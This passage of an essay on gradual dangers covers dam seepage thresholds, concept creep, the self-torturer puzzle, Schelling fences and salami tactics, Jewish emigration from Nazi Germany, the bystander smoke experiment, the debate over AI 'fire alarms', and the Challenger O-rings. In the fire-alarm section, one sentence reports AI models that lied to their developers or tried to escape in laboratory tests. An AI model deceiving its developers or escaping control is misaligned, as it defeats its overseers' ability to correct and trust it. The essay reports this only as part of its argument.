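A written threshold of 100 would trigger after ten years in the slower case. The main advantage of a written threshold over judgement is that it stays at 100 even after people get used to a reading of 90. That advantage disappears if the owner recalculates the threshold from recent readings. FERC advises basing thresholds on a dam's past readings, but this is safe only if somebody keeps the oldest ones, because an instrument with a moving baseline can miss slow growth just as the technician can.

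### When people see the change and call it normal

Moore and colleagues also ran the tweets through software that scores how positive or negative the language is, to check whether people had stopped minding the extreme temperatures. Extreme temperatures still went with more negative language, even where people had largely stopped mentioning them. The researchers read this as "social normalization of extreme conditions rather than adaptation", and called it a boiling frog effect. It is rather different from the effect in the story, because these people were apparently still uncomfortable and had only stopped remarking on the reason.

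Tweets show only what people talk about. Someone who stops posting about the heat may have bought an air conditioner or grown bored with the subject, rather than come to see the heat as normal.

Talking to technicians at a dam would reveal the difference between a moved baseline and a change in what counts as acceptable. One technician thinks seepage has always been around 80. Another knows it used to be 40 but thinks 80 is what you'd expect from an old dam. The first year's log would startle the first technician but wouldn't change the second's mind. The second might even be right, because a higher reading sometimes indicates less danger than it used to, but somebody should have to make that case with evidence about the embankment. If they have all agreed on a limit of 100, they have to discuss it when seepage reaches that level, rather than putting it off indefinitely.

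People can also change what they count as an example of something without deciding to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6 percent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warnings nor payment for staying consistent stopped this. The same shift occurred when participants were asked to identify threatening faces or unethical research proposals and these became rare.

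The signs of a growing danger become more common rather than rarer. Levari and colleagues also tested this direction with coloured dots, and the effect reversed. When blue dots became more common, people became stricter about what they called blue. If the same holds for cracks and wet patches, an inspector at a deteriorating dam will need to see a worse crack each year before writing "serious" in the log. That is quite an extrapolation from coloured dots, and the experiments with faces and research proposals tested only what happens when examples become rarer.

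Lyu, Levari and colleagues reported in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that when people learn after each answer whether they were right, they tend to miss rare examples instead of stretching the category to find more. Dam inspectors get very little such feedback, because a wet patch they wrongly call minor may cause no trouble for years. They would do better with a written definition, such as "serious if the water is cloudy", than with a sense of what serious usually looks like. Organisations can also redefine warning signs, often for less innocent reasons.

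### When people react too much

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu tested when people respond too late to a change and when they don't. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls from a source that started out producing mostly red and might at some point switch permanently to mostly blue. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They knew how likely a switch was and the mix of colours before and after it, so Massey and Wu could compare the participants' estimates with the correct probabilities.

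The correct answers vary widely between settings. In the stable, noisy setting, for example, the chance of a switch before each draw is 2 percent, and a switch raises the share of blue balls only from 40 to 60 percent. In the unstable, clear setting, the chance is 20 percent, and a switch raises the share from 10 to 90 percent.

| Blue balls in a row, from the start | Chance of a switch: stable and noisy | Chance of a switch: unstable and clear |
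|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 69% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | Over 99% |

Massey and Wu found that people respond mainly to the balls they see and pay too little attention to the process that produces them. Someone who answered 30 percent after one blue ball in both settings would be giving ten times the correct figure in one and less than half the correct figure in the other. Participants overreacted most when conditions were stable and the signals noisy, and underreacted most when conditions were unstable and the signals clear.

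Most dams are a stable but noisy setting, because embankments seldom deteriorate suddenly and rain constantly disturbs the weir readings. On this evidence, a technician who relied on judgement would raise too many alarms after wet weeks, whereas the frog story predicts too few.

Both could be true of the same technician. In the experiments, the switch was abrupt, participants knew it might come, and Massey and Wu asked them about it after every ball. Nobody asks a technician who copies a number into a log each week, and a slow rise never produces one reading surprising enough to make the technician wonder whether something has changed. The technician may worry about a single reading of 95 after a storm and think nothing of a climb from 60 to 80 over several years.

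Setting the alarm threshold beforehand helps the engineer avoid both mistakes, because they can then allow for how often embankments weaken and how much rain adds to a reading.

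## When no single step justifies acting

Suppose the seepage at the dam has risen to 105 litres a minute and stayed there. The owner has noticed the rise and knows what it means. But lowering the reservoir costs money, and keeping it full for one more week is very unlikely to bring down the dam. If the chance of collapse is 1 in 5,000 each week, it adds up to about 19 percent over twenty years. Yet waiting one more week never looks reckless, so even an owner who pays full attention can act too late.

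### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the best-known version of this problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting for $10,000 each time, but he can never turn it back. Adjacent settings feel the same to him, so he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial every week. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give back the money to return to 0.

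The man can't blame his choices on ignorance, because each week he may try other settings before the dial goes back to where it was. He can find out what 1,000 feels like before he earns any money. His problem is that his preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thought most people are like this man in some way, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes a doughnut shop on White's way to the train. One doughnut makes practically no difference to White's weight, health or bank account, however many White has already eaten, but a doughnut on every trip would make a large difference.

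It matters that the man knows more offers are coming. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare him with an amnesiac who gets the same offers but forgets each one, expects no others and blames an old injury for the pain. Unlike the self-torturer, the amnesiac seems to have chosen sensibly every time, although both made the same choices and ended up equally badly off.

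### Whether each step really costs nothing

One answer is that the steps only seem harmless. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of their argument, the man tries the settings many times in different orders, describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and then checks how often he used each description. He might have said "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time at one setting and 4 percent at the next. There must be differences like this somewhere between settings 0 and 1,000, because he describes those two settings very differently. He should therefore expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion.

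Invented figures show where this leads. Suppose the man would pay 15*n*² dollars to be rid of the pain at setting *n*.

| Setting | Money received | What he would pay to be rid of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 200 | $2 million | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| 300 | $3 million | $1.35 million | $1.65 million |
| 400 | $4 million | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 600 | $6 million | $5.4 million | $0.6 million |
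| 800 | $8 million | $9.6 million | −$1.6 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $15 million | −$5 million |

The step from *n* to *n* + 1 costs him 15(2*n* + 1) dollars in extra pain. That is less than the $10,000 he gets for each step until he reaches setting 333, and more from there on, so he should stop at 333. Whatever the exact formula, if 1,000 steps together cost $15 million, they cost $15,000 each on average, so at least one must cost more than $10,000.

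Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, which is the same at both settings. They also assume that no amount of money would persuade him to live with the pain at the top settings. If so, the averaging seems to imply that no fortune could make up for one unnoticeable step, which looks odd. Arntzenius and McCarthy can reply that money matters less to the man the richer he gets, so a large but limited dislike of pain might outweigh any sum. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the experimenters could make up for this by paying more at each step. The averaging argument seems sound for anyone who can put a price on the harm, as a dam owner usually can, but it is less convincing for someone who thinks no price would be high enough.

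Their other objection concerns risk. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The smoker then faces the same choice every time, so on the standard theory of rational choice, it makes sense to smoke every cigarette or none. Yet someone who smokes a few and then quits doesn't seem irrational.

The dam owner who waits from week to week is in the same position. If a collapse would cost $500 million, a 1 in 5,000 weekly chance of one costs $100,000 a week on average. An owner who earns $60,000 a week from the stored water should therefore lower the reservoir at once, while one who earns $150,000 should keep it full for all twenty years and accept the 19 percent chance of a collapse. The choice is all or nothing because nothing changes from week to week in this example. In practice, the last few metres of water are worth less than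 the first, as a twentieth cigarette is usually worth less than the first of the day, so an owner could sensibly lower the reservoir partway.

This arithmetic is worth doing whenever someone proposes to wait once more, because a very unlikely event can still carry a large expected loss. But it requires a figure for the weekly risk, which a real owner seldom has.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

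Quinn's answer was that the man should decide at the start where to stop, and then stop there. He may not be able to work out the best setting, but he can choose a reasonable one. The philosopher Erik Carlson suggested a method for choosing, which White adopts provisionally. The man compares only settings far enough apart that he clearly prefers one to the other, and chooses the highest of these settings that is better than all the lower ones he compared. If the man in the table looks at every hundredth setting, he will plan to stop at 300.

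At setting 300, the man will still prefer 301. Quinn thought a plan to stop remains binding if it was reasonable and correctly anticipated all the facts, including what the man would want when he reached the stopping point. Tenenbaum and Raffman question this. If someone plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, that person has more money, feels no worse and hasn't gone all the way to the top, so it is unclear why the extra step was irrational.

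Michael Bratman, another philosopher who defends planning, thinks the man should expect to regret breaking his plan, because if he does not stop where he decided to, he has little reason to think he will keep to any later decision. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has a very good reason to stop later, because the top setting is terrible. Their reply seems right about a perfectly rational person, but whether it applies to a particular dam owner depends on what that owner did the last few times they faced such a decision.

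White has a different complaint about plans. If the man never makes one, vaguely expects to stop at some point and ends up at 1,000, he has broken no plan but has clearly gone wrong. White therefore proposes that he may turn the dial only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset. At setting 250 he may go on, because 300 is better than everything below it. If he has carelessly reached 500, where a plan to stop at 300 would be little help, he must stop at once, because every higher setting is worse than one he has already passed.

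Under White's test, the man should compare each new setting with all the earlier ones, including 0, and not just with his current one. The test sensibly applies only if he could have foreseen his present circumstances. At the dam, an owner who sees a reading of 105 should ask whether a reasonable engineer would have written "wait another week at 105" into the original plan. The owner can reconsider if a technician has since found that rain is running into the weir, but not because losing water is inconvenient, since that was foreseeable from the beginning.

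### Projects with no exact finishing point

Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own answer on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A writer has to spend many hours on the book, but no particular minute is necessary, and stopping to read one more newspaper article will never prevent the writer from finishing. But a writer who reads one more article every time will never finish the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though none of the choices in it is.

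The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make a decent amount of money and to live a life fairly free of pain. He can carry out both only if he sometimes turns down an offer that looks good by itself. He is therefore permitted to stop at any acceptable setting, and he must do so before it is too late. If someone offers him only one step, with no more to follow, he no longer has that permission and should take the money.

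This answer gives the self-torturer very little guidance. White imagines someone writing an article in an office near a leaking nuclear plant. The article is part of a vague project, but the writer could work just as well at home, so staying would be absurd. There must therefore be limits on when a vague project justifies turning down a better option. White argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't supply these limits, and that one obvious way of setting them would send the self-torturer all the way up the dial again.

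Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that vague projects need a new theory. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. This is a puzzle about vague words, and Elson argues that most vague projects may raise no other puzzle. Portmore, in *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each advance best satisfies the self-torturer's preferences but denies that he always ought to advance.

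Tenenbaum and Raffman say that people handle such cases all the time. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web stops with enough time left to finish it. Many people do manage this, but the owner who has put off lowering the reservoir for eleven weeks evidently hasn't, and needs something more definite than permission to stop delaying.

### Why a partly arbitrary line can hold

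Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* argues for a bright line. In its main example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he can do a lot of good with the money and a Gandhi with 99 percent of his pacifism is hardly dangerous. He would be willing to go down to 95 percent. But at 95 percent he cares a little less about pacifism, so he is willing to go down to 90, and so on until he is a murderer.

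Gandhi's situation is worse than the self-torturer's. The self-torturer wants the same things throughout, so he can notice at any point that he is on a bad path. But each pill changes Gandhi's values. At 50 percent he is making no mistake by his own standards, so asking him to reconsider would be useless. A dam owner is in a similar position if each year's high reading makes the next one seem more acceptable.

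Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to promise at the start to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself, he can hand his most precious possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The five-pill limit is a "Schelling fence", named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. Groups use such lines to coordinate, but a line can also help one person manage their own later decisions.

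The essay's other example is someone playing a computer game who has work in the morning and plans to stop at midnight. At midnight, playing for ten more minutes looks very attractive and would mean losing almost no sleep, and the same is true at 12:10. The player can stop by seeing the choice as "Midnight or abandoning the only credible Schelling point and probably playing all night".

Midnight is an arbitrary line. Nothing bad happens at 12:01, and nothing about one more turn gives the player a good reason to stop. The harm comes from how crossing the line affects later decisions. Suppose the player gains 1 unit from ten more minutes of play and loses 50 from a night without sleep. Crossing the line is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of playing all night by less than 2 percentage points. Someone who often plays until morning should expect it to raise the chance by much more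 than that.

This also partly settles the dispute over stopping at 26. A person who reliably stops at sensible places loses very little by going one past 25. Someone with a record of putting things off is no more likely to stop at the next limit than at the last, so Bratman's warning is a good prediction. Most institutions have records that people can check to see which case applies.

The line has to be set in a reasonable place, because the argument for keeping an arbitrary line works equally well for a bad one. A player who must get up at four should not set midnight as the limit just because it is a round number. The argument helps explain why an owner should not argue about the difference between 100 and 103, but it does not show that 100 was low enough.

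### Opponents who choose the size of the steps

Nobody in these examples designed the steps to defeat a particular person, but in other cases somebody does. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes a child whose parents have forbidden going in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the lake, which doesn't count as being "in" it. The child then stands up, since this puts no more of the body in the water, and starts to wade. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

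States can erode each other's commitments in small steps, which Schelling calls "salami tactics". No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over the border, so some trespasses are always too small to trigger a promised response. An opponent can test how small by committing a minor trespass. If the other side protests, the opponent can call it an accident. Otherwise, it sets a precedent for a slightly larger one. If the steps are small enough, no single step ever triggers the response.

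The tactic can fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much. He also suggests that countries that cannot define every violation in advance can defend themselves by responding sharply to a minor one now and then. If each small trespass has a 10 percent chance of provoking a serious response, an opponent who needs twenty of them has only a 12 percent chance of completing them all without provoking one. But some of those responses will punish real accidents, which is dangerous on a border between nuclear powers.

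*Sum-threshold attacks* (TsviBT, 2023) is named for a wider class of attack, in which many acts combine to do harm although each is too small to provoke a response. The acts don't have to be steps along a slope. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, for example, requests from thousands of computers overwhelm a website, and its owner can't easily show that any one request belongs to the attack. Verbal abuse can work similarly, through remarks that sound harmless when the victim repeats them. *Thresholding* (Sabien, 2024) describes someone who sets out to damage a group by repeatedly doing something objectionable but technically defensible, waiting each time for the fuss to die down.

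A rule applied to each act separately cannot stop this, because it doesn't limit the total. Suppose a power company asks the dam's owner each year for permission to store more water, and the owner's policy is to refuse any request for more than 10 centimetres. The company asks for 9 each time. After twenty years the reservoir is 1.8 metres higher, and the owner has never had grounds to refuse. If the policy had instead been to keep the water within 30 centimetres of its original level, the owner would have refused the fourth request. Smaller requests could have raised the water by up to 30 centimetres in total, but no further.

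A running total also makes it easier to tell an attack from chance. TsviBT gives the example of a list of 100 numbers, each blurred by random noise, to which an attacker adds 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 1 in any single number is unremarkable. The noise in the sum of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 20, because random errors partly cancel, while the attacker's additions come to 100. The sum is therefore five standard deviations from where it should be. In general, when *n* acts each shift a quantity by *d* and the noise in each has standard deviation σ, the shift in the total, measured in standard deviations, is

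*nd* / (σ√*n*) = *d*√*n* / σ

A running total grows with every act, so the attacker can hide each act but eventually can't hide them all together. Engineers use a refinement of this idea, the cumulative sum, to detect slow changes that nobody intended. A reader who works in auditing pointed out under TsviBT's post that auditors also have to consider whether small errors in a company's accounts matter when added up.

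Adding up the steps requires someone who knows what to count, though. TsviBT replied to one commenter that victims often don't know what to look for, or can't manage to keep track. A victim of verbal abuse may have no word for what is happening, and the person they complain to may want separate proof of each incident. That demand is a per-step rule, and it makes the victim do at least as much work to report the abuse as the abuser did to commit it.

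A total that never expires has another problem. Even a careful neighbour will commit a small trespass every few years, and after a century these could add up to a grievance. But if the count covers only the past twelve months, a patient opponent can stay just under the limit every year. The best period to count probably depends on whether the effects last. Noise from a party is over the next morning, so old parties can drop out of the count. Territory and extra water in a reservoir stay taken until somebody gives them back, so they should be measured from the original position.

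### Leaving Nazi Germany

When the Nazis took power in January 1933, a little over half a million Jews lived in Germany. Deciding whether to leave meant giving up a home, a profession and often elderly parents, and the persecution came in stages. These are historians' approximate estimates of how many left each year, for Germany in its borders before 1938:

| Year | Jews who left | Events |
|---|---|---|
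| 1933 | 37,000 | Boycott of Jewish shops; the government dismisses most Jewish civil servants |
| 1934 | 23,000 | The exit tax now applies to smaller fortunes |
| 1935 | 21,000 | The Nuremberg Laws take away Jews' rights as citizens |
| 1936 | 25,000 | Berlin hosts the Olympic Games |
| 1937 | 23,000 | Pressure on Jewish businesses grows |
| 1938 | 40,000 | Pogrom of 9–10 November |
| 1939 | 78,000 | War begins in September |
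| 1940 | 15,000 | Germany occupies much of western Europe |
| 1941 | 8,000 | Ban on emigration in October |

Jewish emigration from Germany fell after the first shock and stayed low for years, while the persecution got worse. Some people who had fled in 1933 even came back. After the Nuremberg Laws, the main organisation representing German Jews said publicly that it hoped the laws would provide a basis for a tolerable relationship with the rest of the population. At the time, many people had reason to hope that each new law would be the last, and a family that had put up with the previous ones could usually put up with one more.

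Each year of waiting also made it harder to leave. An exit tax introduced in 1931, before the Nazis took power, took a quarter of the property of emigrants who owned more than 200,000 marks. In 1934 the government lowered that limit to 50,000. Emigrants had to put most of what remained into blocked accounts, and a state bank exchanged it for foreign currency at a loss that kept growing. The right-hand column shows the effect on a family that owned 100,000 marks.

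| Date | Loss on the exchange | Value the family could take abroad |
|---|---|---|
| January 1934 | 20% | 80,000 marks |
| June 1935 | 68% | 24,000 marks |
| October 1936 | 81% | 14,000 marks |
| June 1938 | 90% | 7,500 marks |
| September 1939 | 96% | About 2,000 marks |

Emigrants to Palestine could get better terms under a special agreement. The last row also accounts for a levy the government imposed on Jews after the November 1938 pogrom, supposedly to pay for the damage. A family that waited until the danger was obvious would leave almost penniless, and the country it hoped to enter might refuse to admit poor refugees.

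Almost everyone could see that the attacks of November 1938 were more than another small step. Nazis burned synagogues across the country, and the police sent roughly 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. Many could get out only by promising to emigrate. Almost twice as many Jews left in 1939 as in 1938. But by the middle of 1939, more than 300,000 people were waiting for a place in the American immigration quota for Germany, which allowed about 27,000 a year. At that rate, the list would take 11 years to clear. The war closed many of the remaining routes a few months later.

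In October 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, banned Jewish emigration. About 163,000 Jews were still in Germany, and the Nazis murdered most of them. The lead time needed to emigrate had grown with the danger, so an alarm that would have left enough time in 1935 came too late for many people in 1938.

### How much was misjudgement

Many people wanted to leave but had nowhere to go, so the table of departures does not simply show when people recognised the danger. For most of the 1930s much of the American quota for Germany went unused, largely because consuls turned away applicants who might need public support. When delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in July 1938 to discuss the refugees, hardly any offered to take many more. Other governments let refugees in but did not let them work. The people who stayed were also disproportionately old, and few countries wanted older refugees.

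In *The Refugee's Dilemma*, Buggle, Mayer, Sakalli and Thoenig (2023) tried to separate the influence of peers from the effect of shared local events. They used individual migration records for Germany's Jewish community from 1933 to 1941, and modelled each person's decision as depending partly on the persecution and emigration of that person's peers. Friends who leave at the same time may be responding to the same local events rather than to each other, so the researchers used differences between the cities where peers lived. If conditions in one city drive someone abroad, and a friend in another city then becomes more likely to leave, shared local conditions are a less likely explanation.

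They found that what happened to people's peers did affect their decisions to flee. That makes sense when official information is unreliable, since people can learn things from a friend's arrest or a letter from abroad that newspapers won't report. It also means one person's delay can contribute to another's, and helping one family leave can help others.

The researchers then used the model to estimate that if receiving countries had lifted their restrictions on refugees' work after the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, 12 to 20 percent more Jews would have left Germany and 6 to 10 percent fewer would have died from the persecution. These figures depend on the model and assume that other governments would not have responded by closing their borders. Even so, they make it hard to blame the victims' judgement alone. A better personal alarm would have helped only those who could find a country to take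 them.

Even leaving early did not always keep people safe. Many Jews who had moved to France, Belgium or the Netherlands came under German rule again in 1940.

### Leaving early, or leaving in part

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wrote on the forum LessWrong about grandparents who failed to leave Communist China in time. Readers discussed when such a family should leave. One argued that nobody should expect a clear signal, because a government that wants to keep people in has good reason to close the border before announcing it. Few people have practice making this decision, so most will time it badly.

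The same reader thought that people who expect to end up abroad should usually go at once. Their children will grow up speaking the new language, and they can sell their property while there are still buyers and apply for jobs before other refugees arrive. Someone who waits ten years and leaves the night before a civil war gets none of these advantages. Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the hope of never having to go, and encouraging news that turns out to mean nothing can sustain that hope for years.

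Waiting can still be reasonable when the difference in living standards is large. Suppose a family earns $60,000 a year at home and would earn $30,000 abroad, so a year's delay is worth $30,000 to them. If they would count being trapped as a loss of $3 million, they should wait only while the chance of the exits closing within the year is below 1 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance very precisely, but if the family thinks it is around 5 percent, even a rough estimate is enough to justify leaving. The evidence is also biased, because people remember families who waited too long better than families who gave up good careers to escape a disaster that never came.

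Another reader proposed a hedge. An investor who suspects a bubble can hold part of the money in cash rather than sell everything or keep everything. The reader wasn't sure how to apply this to emigration but suggested a second home abroad, even if it meant a smaller one at home. Hedging seems sensible, particularly through steps that shorten the lead time, such as learning a language, getting a foreign qualification or applying for a visa. A family that takes these steps loses little if the danger passes, and can leave in weeks if it grows, when others would need years.

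German Jews had fewer ways to hedge. Exchange controls made it difficult and risky to move savings abroad. Families could sometimes split up, and after the November pogrom parents sent nearly 10,000 children, mostly from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia, to Britain. Joining the American waiting list was another partial step. It did not oblige anyone to leave, and a family that joined in 1936 was ahead of the hundreds of thousands who joined later.

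## Why alarms are ignored and lines are moved

Jews in Nazi Germany learned from what happened to their friends, and one family's departure could persuade another to leave. Other people's calm can discourage people from acting. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed this in *Group inhibition of bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968) by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires.

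### The room that filled with smoke

In one experiment, researchers let smoke into a room through a wall vent and watched the students inside through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went on writing, and some sat with two other students who knew as little as they did. The researchers ended each session after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see across the room.

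| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 students |
| One student and two calm actors | 1 of 10 students |
| Three students | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups |

Somebody reported the smoke in 38 percent of groups of three, whereas 75 percent of lone students reported it. If each group member had been as likely to report it as a lone student, somebody would have done so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

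Most of the students who stayed told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them denied paying much attention to the others. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, gives Latané and Darley's two explanations: people feel less responsible when somebody else could act, and the presence of others makes them hesitate.

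Eight groups of three is a small sample, but later research supports the general finding. *The bystander-effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in emergencies that looked dangerous. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. A street fight is hard to mistake for something harmless, so the presence of others probably matters most when people can explain the signs away, as they usually can early in a slowly growing danger.

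### What a fire alarm does

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, concluded from the smoke experiment that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. Yet people who would sit through smoke leave when they hear an alarm. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

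Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, because people would always be able to dispute the signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many observers concluded mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Experts have also often failed to recognise when a breakthrough was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky therefore expected people waiting for a clear sign to wait until it was too late.

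The argument includes a test readers can try on themselves. Suppose you think AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and this seems too uncertain to act on. Then imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do. If acting then feels easier, you were hesitating because of other people, since your estimate hasn't changed.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this but thought it was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. The professor who ran it told Grace that the participants were genuine and always reacted more slowly when other people were present, although nobody wrote up the results. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left promptly when a person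 in a vest told them to go.

Grace thinks alarms get people out partly by waking those who are asleep and making an unbearable noise. In schools and offices, alarms also carry the authority of whoever wrote the evacuation rules, who did so in advance and didn't have to look frightened in front of anyone. Any threshold set in advance has the same advantage. Someone who has said "if the alarm goes off, I'll leave" can then leave without seeming to panic.

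The fear of looking frightened may not explain the smoke experiment either. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, students heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. According to a textbook from Macmillan, 85 percent of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The supposed listeners couldn't see one another, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain the difference. Grace also points out that the groups in the smoke experiment were right, since there was no fire.

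Grace's broader objection is that people often act on dangers without a decisive signal. Small groups of scientists worried about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA at first, and they persuaded others as evidence accumulated. Similarly, when there might be a fire, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second goes to look, and each makes it easier for the next person to speak up.

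How far this spreads can depend on one or two people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a crowd of 100 people, one will act unprompted, another will act once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up acting. If the person who was waiting for one person to act now waits for two, only the first person acts, although the two crowds are almost identical. This supports Grace's advice to voice worries early and to avoid laughing at other people's. It also means a crowd's inaction is poor evidence of how worried its members are.

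Grace concedes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. In 2025, *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It web supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, listed AI models that had lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests. People in 2010 had expected such events to alarm the world, but the response was "a collective shrug", and each incident made the next one less newsworthy. The supplement adds that a shock helps mainly those who have already prepared a response. For example, governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, although experts still disagreed about whether a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic.

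California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on advanced AI, so "shrug" is a little too strong. But the disagreement is partly about speed. Gradual persuasion can work well for a danger that grows over decades and still be far too slow for one that grows in two years. Grace's most practical suggestion is that people who want a fire alarm build one by choosing a measurable benchmark, getting respected institutions to agree beforehand on what it means, and publishing how far away it is.

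### When everyone knows where the threshold is

Agreeing on a benchmark is easier than finding out where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this matters in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students could propose a target and announce pledges before they decided.

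Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 chips. Most also reached it when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups contributed fewer than 100 chips on average, too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold.

The reason is that a student gains by keeping a €1 chip when the threshold is uncertain. Suppose the group is on course for exactly 150. If the threshold is known to be 150, keeping the chip saves the student €1 but costs them €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, keeping the chip raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That costs the student 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid back. The student comes out 80 cents ahead, but the group of ten loses €2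 on average and saves only €1.

With these stakes, keeping the chip pays when the range in which the threshold might lie is wider than about 16 chips (15/*w* + 0.05 < 1, where *w* is the width of the range). In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width and found that behaviour changed sharply at such a dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Research that narrows a very wide range to a fairly wide one may therefore change nobody's behaviour.

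A known threshold makes each person's contribution decisive, so nobody can assume that one chip more or less won't matter. An agreed target doesn't have the same effect. Groups with an uncertain threshold also proposed targets and made pledges, but they contributed less than they had promised because nothing happened at the target. An individual can sometimes keep to a clear but arbitrary line because breaking it once makes the next lapse more likely, but a group needs some other consequence at the line. In this game, a fine of more than 80 cents for each missing chip would have been enough.

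The players were students who played once for small sums. They knew exactly how wide the uncertainty was, whereas governments and companies usually have to argue about that too.

### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

People inside an organisation can also move a line through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. The best-known case is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

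The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. The rings were about 7 mm thick, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. After each flight, engineers recovered the boosters and inspected the joints.

| Launch | What the engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a primary ring | They blamed flaws in the protective putty, and flights continued |
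| February 1984 | Another primary ring had lost 1.0 mm | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, found that a ring with 2.4 mm missing still sealed in a laboratory test, and accepted the risk |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot had passed the primary rings in two joints | They judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and the backup was damaged too | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before every flight |

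The engineers used each decision as the baseline for the next. In 1981 any erosion surprised them. By 1984 they had a limit of 2.3 mm, and when the damage went well past that in 1985, they relied on the backup ring.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected an argument for flying that some at NASA had made. They claimed a safety factor of three because gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman replied that a safety factor is a margin for a part working as designed. The designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so erosion showed that something was wrong, however much rubber was left.

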